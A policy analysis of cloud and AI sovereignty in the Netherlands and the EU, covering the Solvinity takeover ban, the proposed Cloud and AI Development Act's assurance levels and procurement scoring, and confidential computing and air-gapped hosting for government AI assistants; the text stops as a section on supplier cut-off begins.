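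In the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026), Aerdts called the screening country-neutral. Techzine's *The Netherlands blocks Kyndryl's acquisition of Solvinity* found no indication of a reason for the ban other than Kyndryl's US nationality. According to the law firm Houthoff's *Kyndryl/Solvinity* (2026), the legal test includes the buyer's ties to a foreign state, and the government counted exposure to US extraterritorial law as such a tie. The test applies to buyers from every country, but American companies will find it very hard to pass.

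Solvinity and its majority shareholder, Host Lux of Luxembourg, lodged an objection and asked a Rotterdam court to suspend the ban. On 14 July the court refused, mainly because the companies could wait for the government's review without irreversible harm. The ruling was provisional and left most of their arguments undecided (Loyens & Loeff, *Dutch court rejects request to suspend prohibition on public interest concerns*). But the judge accepted the government's view of the risk. He noted that Solvinity has extensive access to highly confidential information, some of it from the criminal justice system, and that the US government could order Kyndryl to keep a request secret. Privacy First, a campaign group that intervened against the sale, reproduces this passage of the ruling in *Court upholds ban on US takeover of DigiD provider Solvinity* (2026). The judge held that even a limited risk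 could be unacceptable, given the consequences if it materialised.

The ban therefore rests more on how bad disclosure would be than on how likely it is. That is defensible for a system used by almost the whole adult population, but it sets a low threshold, which could justify barring American ownership of many government suppliers.

The judge told the government to examine lesser measures, such as encrypting all the data and leaving the key with the government or a third party. On 13 October 2026 Aerdts told parliament that she had reviewed the facts again, with additional research, and still considered the ban necessary (letter in 1848.nl, *Afronding bezwaarprocedure voorgenomen overname van Solvinity*, 2026). Outsiders will struggle to check that conclusion because in June she declined to publish the analyses behind the ban, citing business secrets and national security (Aerdts, *Antwoord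 van staatssecretaris Aerdts*, 2026). The Rotterdam judge also criticised her for withholding too much from the other parties.

By then Kyndryl had withdrawn its bid for Solvinity, as Gore-Langton's *US tech firm drops takeover bid for DigiD operator Solvinity* (2026) reported in August. Nieuws.nl's *Solvinity-verkoop* (2026) reported on 3 December that the seller, the company behind Solvinity, had appealed. Logius's contract runs until August 2028 at the latest. The government is preparing the next tender under defence and security procurement law, which gives it more room to limit national security risks. Biometric Update found no public evidence that US authorities had sought DigiD data or that Kyndryl or Solvinity had mishandled Dutch government data.

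Kyndryl also leads a consortium that is building two data centres for the Dutch defence ministry, which critics might call inconsistent. The government responds that a contractor differs from an owner. The ministry will own the centres once they are finished, whereas buying Solvinity would have given Kyndryl control of a company already inside the government's systems.

### Microsoft in Paris and The Hague

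On 10 June 2025, Anton Carniaux, the director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data, entrusted to Microsoft through a public purchasing body, would never go to the US government without the French authorities' agreement. Carniaux said he could not, but added that this had never happened and that Microsoft contests requests it considers unfounded. His answer concerned what the law could require of Microsoft and does not prove that the company has disclosed any such data.

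The episode at the International Criminal Court concerned access to a service. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against people involved in the court's work, and its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first target. American companies may not normally provide services to a sanctioned person. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Later accounts often describe this as a loss by the whole court. In November 2026 Berro and Ersen of Reuters quoted a T-Systems executive describing the court's "temporary loss of access to Microsoft services". T-Systems sells a competing sovereign cloud, a hosting service designed to limit foreign control.

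Microsoft rejects that version. It says it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection, and that it never stopped or suspended its services to the court. In both accounts Khan lost access, but it is unclear whether Microsoft or the court's own administrators disconnected him, and under what pressure.

Microsoft's distinction between an official and the institution may soon matter much more. In October 2026 the United States announced sanctions against the court itself, according to a separate item listed with The Hague Insider's *Dutch government upholds ban on Kyndryl takeover of DigiD supplier Solvinity* (2026). The Dutch foreign minister urged the EU to use its blocking statute, which bars European companies from complying with specified foreign sanctions. The statute could bind a supplier's European subsidiary but would not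 release the American parent from US law.

### The American reply

On 23 November 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent US diplomats a cable telling them to defend the CLOUD Act. He said misconceptions about the law had led to American companies being excluded from sensitive projects, according to Hindustan Times' *Rubio tells diplomats to defend law that lets US access American tech*, which drew on Reuters' account. He named France's SecNumCloud certificate for cloud services, the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act and a debate in Malaysia. Diplomats had until 19 December to raise the matter with foreign governments, and were to stress that requests under the law are subject to Justice Department oversight and judicial review, while Chinese law gives companies no effective right of appeal.

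Much of this fairly answers the more exaggerated claims about the CLOUD Act. A judge's warrant is a serious safeguard, and European states claim comparable powers. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which most of them have joined, requires each member to be able to order people on its territory to produce data they possess or control. The EU's 2023 e-evidence regulation lets judicial authorities in one member state order a provider that serves the EU market to produce data, wherever the data is stored. The Dutch research that rated disclosure under the Act as unlikely also supports Rubio.

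His reply is weaker on intelligence collection. Van Marum's answer to parliament also named the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 of that law then allowed agencies to collect foreigners' communications from US providers without an individual warrant for each target, so assurances about warrants under the CLOUD Act do not address that concern. They also do not address the concern raised by Khan's email account, because sanctions can cut off a customer without anyone requesting files.

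The European Commission told Reuters that its proposal balances technological sovereignty with openness to like-minded partners. Biometric Update's description partly supports this, since the proposal does not exclude American companies outright and offers a way to recognise some providers from outside the EU. American companies would still face extra hurdles for the most sensitive government work, and Rubio objects to those hurdles.

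### What local hosting changes

Suppose the Dutch benefits agency wants its assistant to run on servers in the Netherlands. It could rent them from a foreign company's subsidiary or from a provider under Dutch control. The two options affect the four powers differently.

| Power | Local servers, foreign-controlled provider | Local servers, domestically controlled provider |
|---|---|---|
| Read the data | Local courts and inspectors gain reach; the foreign state can still order the parent to produce data | No foreign parent to order; foreign subcontractors may still have access |
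| Change the model | No change; the provider can install new versions remotely | The domestic provider controls installation if it holds the weights |
| Stop the service | Local courts can order the operator to continue; the parent may still withdraw accounts or support | No foreign owner can order a shutdown; foreign software suppliers may end support |
| Decide who may use it | No change; the foreign state's sanctions still bind the parent | The domestic provider decides, within domestic law and its licences |

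Residency alone mostly affects the power to read, which it gives to a local authority without taking it from the foreign one. Its effect on the power to stop depends on whether the local operator could keep the system running without its parent company. AWS said that a test in October 2026 had shown that its European Sovereign Cloud could operate independently of infrastructure outside the EU. The test is useful evidence about what would happen if the connection were cut, but it cannot establish how AWS's parent company would respond to an order from an American court.

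## How the EU ranks cloud providers by independence from foreign control

AWS ran its October 2026 test itself, and a Dutch agency would have no common standard for comparing the result with a rival's promises. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, proposed on 3 June 2026, would create such a standard. Cloud services would earn one of four assurance levels, from 1 (basic) to 4 (most independent of foreign control), and public bodies could normally buy only services recognised at the level their work requires. The proposal also covers research funding, faster permits for data centres and joint public purchasing. It will not be binding until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agree on a text.

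### What each level demands

The levels are cumulative, so a provider that fails one requirement of level 2 cannot reach level 3. The main demands in the table, and the share of government data that the Commission expects at each level, come from *Cloud*, an article on the German site digital-magazin.de. The level 4 share is what remains after subtracting the other three.

| Level | Main demand | Proof | Expected share of government data |
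|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data in European data centres | Provider's own assessment | 70% |
| 2 | No remote shutdown by a state outside the EU | Independent audit | 20% |
| 3 | Seat and control in the EU; staff with European nationality | Independent audit | 9% |
| 4 | Further requirements on hardware | Independent audit | About 1% |

Level 1 resembles a data residency rule and has the same limits. Level 2 concerns the power to stop the service. Level 3 also limits the power to read the data by ruling out a foreign parent company.

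The nationality rule closes a smaller gap. American sanctions bind US citizens wherever they work, so an American administrator at a Dutch company could have to choose between her employer's contract and US law. On this summary, level 3 depends on the company and its staff, so a European provider that runs licensed foreign software could qualify. Level 4 will be hard for AI services to reach because American firms design most advanced chips.

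The detailed criteria are in an annex that the Commission must review at least every 18 months. The Commission could amend them without a new law, unless Parliament or the Council objected within two months. This lets the scale keep up with technology, but the requirements could change after a provider has rebuilt its service to reach level 3.

### How a provider earns a level

A provider applies to the authority of the member state where it has its main establishment. For level 1, the provider assesses itself, publishes a statement of conformity and takes legal responsibility for it. The authority then checks the evidence, except that statements by small and medium-sized companies count automatically in every member state. This keeps costs low for small hosts, but it also means that some of the providers holding most government data would have no outside check of their claims in advance.

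For levels 2 to 4, the provider chooses and pays an independent auditor. The auditor must not have audited the same provider under the Act in the previous ten years or sold it related services in the previous 12 months, and its fee may not depend on the result. If the audit opinion is positive, the national authority has 60 days to assess the evidence and draft a decision, and authorities in other EU countries then have 60 days to object. If none objects, the recognition applies across the EU. An authority whose objection fails can take the case to the Commission, whose decision is binding. An auditor reviews the result every year.

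Providers would have to report any change that might affect their level. If the Act had been in force when Kyndryl bid for Solvinity, a completed sale would have put any level 3 recognition of Solvinity's services in doubt. The authority could have withdrawn the recognition, but stopping the sale would still have required an investment ban like the one the Dutch government imposed.

### Which level an agency needs

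Member states would have to carry out risk assessments within a year of the Act's entry into force and at least every two years after that. Each government would identify the public activities that use cloud services and help to preserve public order. It would then assign each one level 2, 3 or 4, based on the sensitivity and volume of the data, the risk of unlawful access by a foreign state and the effect of a disruption. Other public activities would need only level 1.

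Officials could reasonably disagree about the benefits agency's level. A day without its drafting assistant would delay some letters, which suggests level 1. A foreign government obtaining the medical evidence of every disability claimant would be much more serious, which points to level 3. A ministry might also separate the system that pays benefits from the assistant that drafts letters, because a payment outage would soon leave people without money.

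The Commission would prescribe the method, including how states must use the highest level for their most critical activities, such as defence. States would report their results within three months. If the Commission found a level inappropriate, it could set a different one.

An agency that had to change provider would get at most 12 months. That is tight, because moving DigiD's platform could take that long even after a tender. The Act therefore seems to rely on agencies starting to prepare before their risk assessment is final.

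Agencies could avoid the rules in exceptional, justified cases: if no recognised service or reasonable alternative existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more. An agency buying AI might argue that no recognised service offers a comparable model. The Act gives no figure for a disproportionate cost.

### How the levels apply to AI

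The Commission's definition of a cloud service includes on-demand access to an AI system that someone else hosts and operates remotely. It covers only the delivery of the AI system, not the system itself or its underlying model.

The benefits agency's hosted assistant would therefore need a recognised level, which would describe the provider's servers, staff and owners, but not who trained the model or how well it works. A level 4 service could host a model trained in the United States or China. The developer cannot read data or switch off a copy on someone else's servers unless the provider gives it access. The agency still has to test the model, as it does when a service has a FedRAMP certificate.

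A developer that sells its own hosted model to European public bodies would also count as a provider and need recognition. An American developer could seek level 1, and possibly level 2. Level 3 would normally require it to give the weights to a provider under European control. Developers closely protect the weights of their best models, so an agency that needs level 3 may have to choose between open-weight models and whichever closed models developers are willing to license. The scale is most likely to reduce the capability available to government users at level 3.

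The levels would not apply if the agency ran an open-weight model on its own servers, because it would not be buying a cloud service.

### The exception for associated third countries

Article 18 would let the Commission open level 3 to providers controlled from particular non-EU countries. The Commission would make this decision for a country as a whole, not company by company. The country would have to meet six conditions:

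1. The EU has formally recognised its data protection as adequate.
2. It has no measures giving it control over the provider that would conflict with the Data Act's limits on government access to data.
3. It has no measures to make the provider disrupt a service or enforce sanctions, unless those are legitimate under EU or national law.
4. It has no measures that impede the provider from supplying state-of-the-art technology.
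5. Its market is open to EU cloud services.
6. It gives EU-controlled services equivalent access to its public procurement.

On a plain reading, the United States would struggle to meet the conditions. The EU's adequacy decision covers only American companies that certify under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, and the Commission would have to consider that limit. The CLOUD Act raises problems under the second condition, sanctions like those that cut off Karim Khan under the third, and American export controls under the fourth.

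According to *Cloud*, the German news site netzpolitik.org nevertheless thinks the draft could allow American companies to qualify. Much depends on how the Commission interprets "no measures in place". If a law counts as a measure simply because a state could use it, few countries with strong intelligence agencies will qualify. If the Commission asks only whether the law has enough safeguards, the United States could point to judicial warrants and a provider's right to object, but neither addresses the condition on sanctions.

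The Commission discussed its plans with Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which all have adequacy decisions, while it prepared the proposal. The United Kingdom's order to Apple over encrypted backups might count against the country under the second condition.

### SecNumCloud and S3NS

France had already tested many of these ideas in SecNumCloud, a certification scheme run by its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* identifies the scheme as a source of concepts that the proposal would extend across the EU. SecNumCloud began as a demanding security certificate, and the version published in 2022 added protection against non-EU law.

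A SecNumCloud provider must have its seat in the EU. No single non-EU company may hold more than 24 per cent of its capital or voting rights, and non-EU companies together may not hold more than 39 per cent. The provider may use foreign suppliers, but they must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data, and the provider must be able to keep the service running on its own. The ownership limits deal with foreign orders to the provider, while the technical rules deal with foreign orders to its suppliers.

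S3NS runs Google's cloud software, but the French defence and technology group Thales controls the company, and Google is a minority partner. S3NS operates the service from its own data centres in France with its own staff, and it checks Google's software updates before installing them. An American court can order Google to hand over customers' files, but Google has neither the files nor an administrator account that would give it access to them. ANSSI granted S3NS the SecNumCloud certificate in December 2025.

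The arrangement lets French agencies use Google's tools without giving Google access to their data. If the US government barred Google from supplying S3NS, the installed software would keep running, but it would become harder to secure each month without Google's fixes. Under the proposed Act, S3NS looks like a plausible candidate for level 3, though level 4's hardware requirements would be harder to meet.

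### The Commission's 2025 framework and the April 2026 contracts

The Commission also developed a scale for its own purchases, the Cloud Sovereignty Framework, which it published in October 2025 for a tender worth up to €180 million. Bidders answered questions under eight objectives, each with a fixed weight.

| Objective | What it examines | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Ownership, decision-making and investment in the EU | 15% |
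| Legal and jurisdictional | Exposure to non-EU law | 10% |
| Data and AI | Control over data, encryption keys and AI services | 10% |
| Operational | Ability to run the service without foreign help | 15% |
| Supply chain | Origin of hardware and software | 20% |
| Technology | Open standards and freedom to inspect and change the software | 15% |
| Security and compliance | Certificates and EU-based security operations | 10% |
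| Environmental | Energy use and resilience | 5% |

The sovereignty score is a weighted average. For each objective, the Commission divides the bidder's points by the maximum available and multiplies the result by the weight. It then adds up the eight results:

score = Σ (points for the objective ÷ maximum points) × weight

A weighted average lets strength in one area hide a serious weakness in another. A bidder with no points for legal exposure and full marks for everything else would score 90 out of 100. The Commission therefore also set a minimum level for each objective, on a scale from 0 to 4, and rejected bids that fell below any of them. The proposed Act keeps minimum levels but drops the average, since at level 3 strong hardware cannot make up for foreign ownership.

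In April 2026 the Commission awarded contracts to four groups made up mostly of European suppliers. One of them, led by the Belgian telecoms company Proximus, includes S3NS. The framework allows this because foreign technology lowers the supply chain score but does not exclude a bid that meets every minimum. The Commission hopes other public bodies will buy in the same way.

### Conditions of entry and points in a tender

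An assurance level is a minimum requirement, so if the benefits agency needs level 2, it must reject a level 1 service, however cheap or capable it is. Separately, Article 32 requires agencies buying innovative cloud services or AI systems to award some points for "Union added value", which is a bidder's contribution to European industry, such as using software, hardware or models developed in the EU. Using an EU-developed model therefore earns a bidder points, although a model's origin does not affect the assurance level.

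These points must be ancillary and "not decisive in the award of the contract". Article 32 sets no numerical limit, but a recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, suggests a ceiling of 15 points out of 120.

Suppose the agency needs level 2 and allots 60 points to price, 45 to technical quality and 15 to Union added value. The cheapest bid gets all 60 price points, and a more expensive one gets 60 times the cheapest price divided by its own price. Two invented companies, both recognised at level 2, compete. Atlas, the subsidiary of an American company, bids €900,000, and Noord, a Dutch company offering a European model, bids €1 million.

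| Criterion | Atlas | Noord |
|---|---|---|
| Price (60) | 60 | 54 |
| Technical quality (45) | 38 | 35 |
| Subtotal (105) | 98 | 89 |
| Union added value (15) | 2 | 13 |
| Total (120) | 100 | 102 |

Atlas leads by 9 points on price and quality, but Noord gains 11 on added value and wins by 2. If Atlas had scored 41 for quality, it would have led by 12 and won 103 to 102. Added value changes the winner whenever the trailing bid gains more there than the other bid's lead on price and quality. Added value is capped at 15 points, so a lead of more than 15 is always safe.

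If the two bids were equal in quality, Noord's 11-point advantage would let it win at a price up to about 22 per cent higher than Atlas's. An advantage of the full 15 points would allow a price up to a third higher. Giving price more weight would shrink these percentages.

In the example, added value decided the contract, which seems to conflict with the rule that it must not be decisive. Any criterion that carries points can decide the winner when bids are close, so the rule probably means that added value may not outweigh a clear advantage in price and quality. A losing bidder could still challenge that interpretation in court. The points don't improve claimants' privacy, since both companies had already met the conditions of level 2. They serve industrial policy, and an agency should justify the extra €100,000 on that basis.

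### What the scale might achieve

The Commission's argument starts from European companies' share of the EU cloud market, which fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered. Three non-EU companies hold more than 70 per cent. *Cloud* cites a European Parliament study that puts the European share at 13 per cent. These figures cover all customers, so shares among government customers may differ, but they explain why an agency that wants a local provider often has few to choose from.

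The European Commission also concedes that earlier rules did little to change this. Enforcement of data protection law led public bodies and providers to tighten their contracts, but produced "compliance solutions rather than concrete changes". Data residency met only some of the requirements for sensitive uses. These shortcomings support a rule that addresses who can shut off a service and who owns the provider. A single recognition valid across the EU would also help smaller hosts, which now face different national standards when they sell abroad.

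In Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion argue that the Act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to shift the market. They object that the Commission describes dependence as a question of sovereignty but regulates it as a security risk, and that the public-order threshold limits the Act's reach. The expected shares of government data support their view. If 90 per cent of the data stays at levels 1 and 2, where the exception for third countries implies that foreign-controlled providers can qualify, most of the market stays open to the companies that already dominate it. European suppliers would have a protected market in the remaining tenth, plus any business the added value points bring them.

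According to the consultancy Gartner, cited in ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims*, a fifth of European workloads are shifting to local clouds, and spending on sovereign cloud infrastructure in the region will triple between 2025 and 2027. This suggests demand, although the workload figure covers business as well as government and does not show whether services worked as well after the move.

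### Cost and trade objections

The European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank, estimates that the Act would cost €115 billion over a decade, against the Commission's upper estimate of €18 billion. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, paid for the study. Up to €80 billion of the total would fall on private companies. The Act does not require most of this spending, because Article 31 lets private companies in critical sectors assess their own risks and gives the Commission power to impose duties later. But the Commission expects regulated industries to copy public-sector requirements, so some of the private spending is likely.

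Even without the private sector, the study puts the direct exposure of public budgets at €33.3 billion, nearly twice the Commission's upper figure for the whole Act. Most of the total comes from rewriting software built around one provider's tools. For the benefits agency, moving the claims files would be much easier than rebuilding every connection between the assistant and the case-management system. The study's funding is a reason for caution, but the official estimate has had problems too. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* records a negative second opinion on the impact assessment from the Commission's internal reviewers, who cleared a revised version in May 2026 while asking for further improvements.

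CCIA Europe (2026) objected to the ownership and nationality rules on trade grounds, calling the proposal discriminatory and arguing that it would force companies to reorganise global operations without improving security. It wants technical safeguards in place of tests based on origin, and an exemption from Article 18 for partners with procurement agreements with the EU. Part of this is feasible, since SecNumCloud's technical rules keep a foreign supplier away from the data, but ANSSI applies them together with ownership limits. A technical safeguard gives less protection if a foreign-owned provider operates it, because a court could order the provider to change it.

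The World Trade Organization's procurement agreement generally obliges its members to treat one another's suppliers equally, but it allows exceptions for measures necessary to protect public order. The Commission relies on that exception, so the Act ties levels 2 to 4 to public order. Applying those levels to every public website would weaken the legal defence, while applying them narrowly would strengthen Warso and Irion's criticism. The Commission cannot fully satisfy both its trading partners and those who want European demand to build European suppliers.

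CCIA Europe's complaint about 27 diverging national regimes is stronger than its claim that the rules do nothing for security. One government could place a benefits system at level 1 while another places the same kind of system at level 3, and a provider serving both would need two versions of its service. The Commission's power to correct national assessments helps, but the Commission would have to use it often.

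### The negotiations in Parliament and the Council

Parliament's two lead negotiators want to remove much of that national discretion. Diego Solier, a Spanish conservative on the industry committee, and Reinier van Lanschot, a Dutch Green on the internal market committee, presented a joint draft report on 11 November 2026. According to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026), they warned that the Commission's version could allow "label shopping", in which a provider seeks the most lenient route to a label. The risk is real because providers choose their own auditors, and other authorities' right to object only partly limits it. The draft calls for common standards and accredited auditors.

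techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* explains that the draft report would also replace national decisions about which sectors need which level with a fixed EU list. Private operators in critical sectors such as energy, transport and health care would have to assess whether their critical activities need level 2, 3 or 4. The requirement would apply only to those activities, provided the company kept its critical systems separate. The EU list would reduce differences between countries, but it would also make the think tank's estimate of private costs more relevant.

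The draft is not Parliament's final position. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), several EU stakeholders support the proposal, while the critics who call it discriminatory are mostly from outside the EU. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions, welcomed the aim but asked for the funding to be secured "rather than assumed" (EESC's *Cloud and AI Development Act*).

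Parliament and the Council have an equal say over the Act, and *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), from the law firm blog Inside Global Tech, predicts that the four levels will be one of the main points of dispute in their negotiations. The Act would apply one year after it enters into force, so even if they adopted it in 2027, agencies would not have to buy recognised services before 2028. The Commission's budget plan includes a start-up period from 2028 to 2030.

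## Technical limits on the company that runs the servers

Ownership rules and court orders govern what a provider may do, and engineers can add technical limits that apply whoever owns the provider. They can encrypt the agency's data, shield the computation from the server's operator, or install the whole system where the provider has no connection to it.

### Encryption under the customer's keys

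Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Cloud providers routinely encrypt files on their disks and messages crossing their networks, but they usually hold the keys too. This protects the data from someone who steals a disk, but not from the provider or a court that can give the provider orders.

Many providers let customers supply their own encryption key, an option called "bring your own key". According to ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), the customer must still trust the provider, whose systems use the key. An agency gets more protection by keeping the key outside the provider's cloud, in equipment that it or another company runs. The cloud service must then send that equipment a request to unlock each file, which the agency can refuse. If the agency withdraws the key, even the provider's backups become unreadable.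 This setup is less reliable, because a failure of the cloud, the key equipment or the link between them would stop the whole system.

Encryption keys held by the customer do not protect data during inference, because the chips have to work on readable text. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists what normally sits unencrypted in a server's memory while a model runs: the question, the answer, the intermediate results the model keeps about the conversation, and the weights. The benefits agency could keep every claimant's file under its own key and still expose an extract to the provider each time a caseworker asks for a summary. The Rotterdam judge in the Solvinity case suggested encrypting all the data and leaving the key with the government. That would protect stored records, but the company running the platform could still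 reach data during processing.

### How confidential computing closes the gap

Confidential computing protects data during processing by keeping it inside an area of the hardware that the server's operator cannot read. Suppose the benefits agency rents a server with NVIDIA chips and runs its assistant there. The process has five steps:

1. The server starts a confidential virtual machine, a software computer whose memory the processor encrypts. The provider's own software, which divides the server among customers, never receives the key. The GPU, the chip that runs the model, also starts in a confidential mode and encrypts its traffic with the processor.
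2. The processor produces an attestation report. It gives the processor's model, its firmware version and a fingerprint of the software loaded, which changes if anyone alters that software. The processor signs the report with a key built into the hardware, and the chipmaker vouches for that key. The GPU produces a report of its own.
3. The agency's key server checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. If everything matches, it releases the key that opens the claimants' files. If anything differs, it withholds the key.
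4. The extracts travel encrypted to the GPU, which decrypts them and computes on readable text in its own memory. Edgeless Systems, which sells software of this kind, explains that NVIDIA's H100 chip blocks outside access to that memory. The chip also switches off counters that could give an observer hints about the data.
5. The answer leaves the protected area encrypted. When the virtual machine shuts down, its temporary memory key disappears, and the GPU wipes its memory. Anything the software saved to disk remains there.

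The attestation fingerprint shows that the expected software is running, which is useful only if the agency has checked that software. An assistant that copies every question to an outside support tool would still pass attestation if the agency had approved that version. The fingerprint can also prevent the provider from swapping the model unnoticed, if the approved software checks the weights before loading them.

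The same steps can protect the developer. A developer can keep the weights encrypted and release the key only to a machine that passes attestation, so a provider could host a closed model without being able to copy it. This might persuade some American developers to license their models to a European host at assurance level 3, although they would have to trust the hardware with their most valuable asset. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposals for checking how companies train frontier models, some of which also use attestation.

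Some providers sell a "confidential service" that runs on their own protected machines and serves many customers at once. ANSSI says customers can never meaningfully attest such a service and should treat it like the ordinary version. Such a hosted model may be better protected against intruders, but the agency still has to trust the provider's account of what happens to its questions.

### What the protection costs

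Asad and Grunseid measured how much the protection slowed a server with eight B200 chips, from NVIDIA's recent Blackwell generation, by running each workload with the protection on and with it off. The output of a model with 229 billion weights fell by about 1.5 per cent on four chips and about 3 per cent on eight. Training lost 10 to 13 per cent of its speed. On a single chip, a common serving program lost 35 to 39 per cent in its standard form, but less than 1 per cent when patched and properly configured.

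The difference comes from encrypting the channel that carries commands from the processor to the GPU. The GPU calculates as fast as before, but each command takes about 12 microseconds longer. Asad and Grunseid's test program needed about 181 commands for each step of text generation, and the step took 6,358 microseconds with the protection on and 2,644 without it. When they bundled the commands into one, the step took 2,589 microseconds with the protection and 2,500 without. The 12 microseconds per command account for only about 2,200 of the roughly 3,700 extra microseconds in the slow case, and Asad and Grunseid treat the figure as a minimum. Encrypting the traffic between GPUs adds a separate delay, which is why eight chips lost more than four.

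Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing, and they did not measure start-up or attestation time. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025), a study from ETH Zurich, reports speed losses of similar size on the older H100. They were 4 to 8 per cent, and shrank as the chip processed more requests and longer texts at once. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the H200. A small office with few caseworkers online would therefore lose proportionally more speed than a national service, though processing long medical files would reduce its loss. Speed is no longer a good reason to refuse confidential computing, provided the agency or its provider can configure the software.

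The GPU generation affects security as well as speed. On servers with eight H100 or H200 chips, NVIDIA offers a mode that leaves the traffic between GPUs unencrypted to improve performance. The Blackwell generation encrypts this traffic. An agency whose model needs several chips should ask which generation it is renting.

### Known weaknesses

Cloud providers often put some of their own code inside the protected area, including the firmware that starts the virtual machine. Customers usually cannot inspect this code, so they cannot verify everything that handles their data. *A Cloudy View on Trust Relationships of CVMs* (Eisoldt, Galanou and colleagues, 2026) examined the leading providers' offerings and found that the providers kept control of critical parts of the trusted software and sometimes intervened in attestation. This undermines the technology's main claim, that customers need not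 trust the provider.

A hostile operator can also attack from outside the protected area, by interrupting the machine at chosen moments or inferring secrets from its timing and memory use. Researchers have found such weaknesses regularly for about ten years. In April 2026 a team at ETH Zurich disclosed a flaw in AMD's protection that let a malicious host read and alter protected memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. The host could also forge attestation reports, which would defeat the check in step 3. Chipmakers issue fixes, so the agency's key server should reject machines with outdated firmware.

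The link between the attestation report and the network connection can also fail. Researchers at TU Dresden showed that several protocols that link them let an attacker redirect a customer to a compromised machine. SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* described this as a possible flaw in the whole approach. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* replies that the researchers broke one way of building the connection and left the hardware and attestation intact. Anjuna sells a competing design, but the distinction is fair. An agency using an affected protocol remains exposed until its supplier replaces it.

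AMD and Intel do not promise to prevent sophisticated physical attacks, according to *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025). The customer therefore has to trust whoever controls the building, normally the provider. A standard attestation report also does not show where the machine is, so it cannot prove compliance with a data residency rule.

Confidential computing moves trust from the provider to the chipmaker. For a Dutch agency worried about American orders, the chipmaker may be the harder problem. The protection assumes that nobody has compromised the manufacturer, and ANSSI says it does not cover attackers with the power to coerce suppliers. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, so the United States may have jurisdiction over both the provider and the chipmaker. Still, forcing a chipmaker to sabotage its products or surrender its signing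 keys would go much further than demanding a customer's files under the CLOUD Act.

ANSSI recommends switching the protection on as an extra layer but not relying on it against a hostile provider. It also considers the technology insufficient, on its own, to meet SecNumCloud's rules on foreign law, and notes that no chip had been certified for this use under the main international scheme for evaluating security products. This standard is sensible for secret files, but the protection is more useful than ANSSI's summary suggests for a benefits agency that mainly fears a curious administrator or a routine court order. A provider that would have to attack its own customer's machine to read a file can better argue that the file is outside its "control", although a US court might not accept that argument.

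None of this affects the power to stop the service. Whoever runs the server can turn it off, with or without confidential computing.

### Separate regions, local operators and air gaps

Isolating a system changes who runs the machines or whether anyone outside can reach them. A dedicated government region can restrict which of the provider's employees have access, but the provider still runs the region and keeps its powers, as in the Azure example.

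A local operator is a domestic company that runs foreign software in its own data centres, as S3NS does with Google's. In Luxembourg, the telecoms company Proximus plans to offer a version of Microsoft's software that works without a connection to Microsoft (Phillips, 2026, *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models*). The powers to read and stop then pass to the operator rather than the agency, but the agency gains a supplier that answers to domestic courts. The software's owner may still choose who can be an operator. Microsoft requires a partner it has certified to install Microsoft 365 Local, the version of its office software for customers' own servers (DeMichillie, 2025, *Azure Local*).

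An air-gapped installation gives the most control to the agency, and it no longer requires an open-weight model. The air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud can run Google's Gemini models on the customer's premises. Google surveys the site and a hardware partner delivers the racks. The agency's staff download the software on a connected computer, verify its fingerprint and carry it in on a portable drive. Google cannot read the agency's questions or alter the installed model from outside. The same point came up in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for government.

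| | Government region | Local operator, foreign software | Air-gapped on the agency's premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the data | Provider | Local operator | Agency |
| Change the model | Provider | Operator installs what the foreign supplier releases | Agency installs what the supplier releases |
| Stop the service | Provider or agency | Operator or agency | Agency; possibly the supplier, when a licence expires |
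| Decide who may use it | Provider admits the agency | Operator admits the agency; the supplier licenses the operator | Supplier approves the sale; agency admits staff |
| Security patches | Provider writes and installs them | Foreign supplier writes them, operator installs them | Supplier writes them, agency carries them in |
| Licence checks | Through the agency's account | Between operator and supplier | At activation and renewal, in Microsoft's case |
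| Spare parts | Provider | Operator, from outside manufacturers | Agency, from outside manufacturers |

The supplier can still have considerable power over who gets the system. To buy the disconnected version of Azure Local, Microsoft's system for customers' own servers, an agency must have an enterprise agreement, approved hardware and a business need that Microsoft accepts. *Azure Local Disconnected looks the part for sovereignty. It isn’t*, an opinion article in Computer Weekly, reports that Microsoft may take up to ten business days to decide, and questions why anyone calls such a product sovereign. This criticism is strongest before the sale, because Microsoft's approval matters much less once the system is running without a connection, at least until the licence comes up for renewal.

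### When the supplier stops serving an air-gapped installation

Suppose the benefits agency runs its assistant on air-gapped Azure Local, and the US government then bars Microsoft from serving the agency. Microsoft's published terms are detailed enough to work out much of what would happen.

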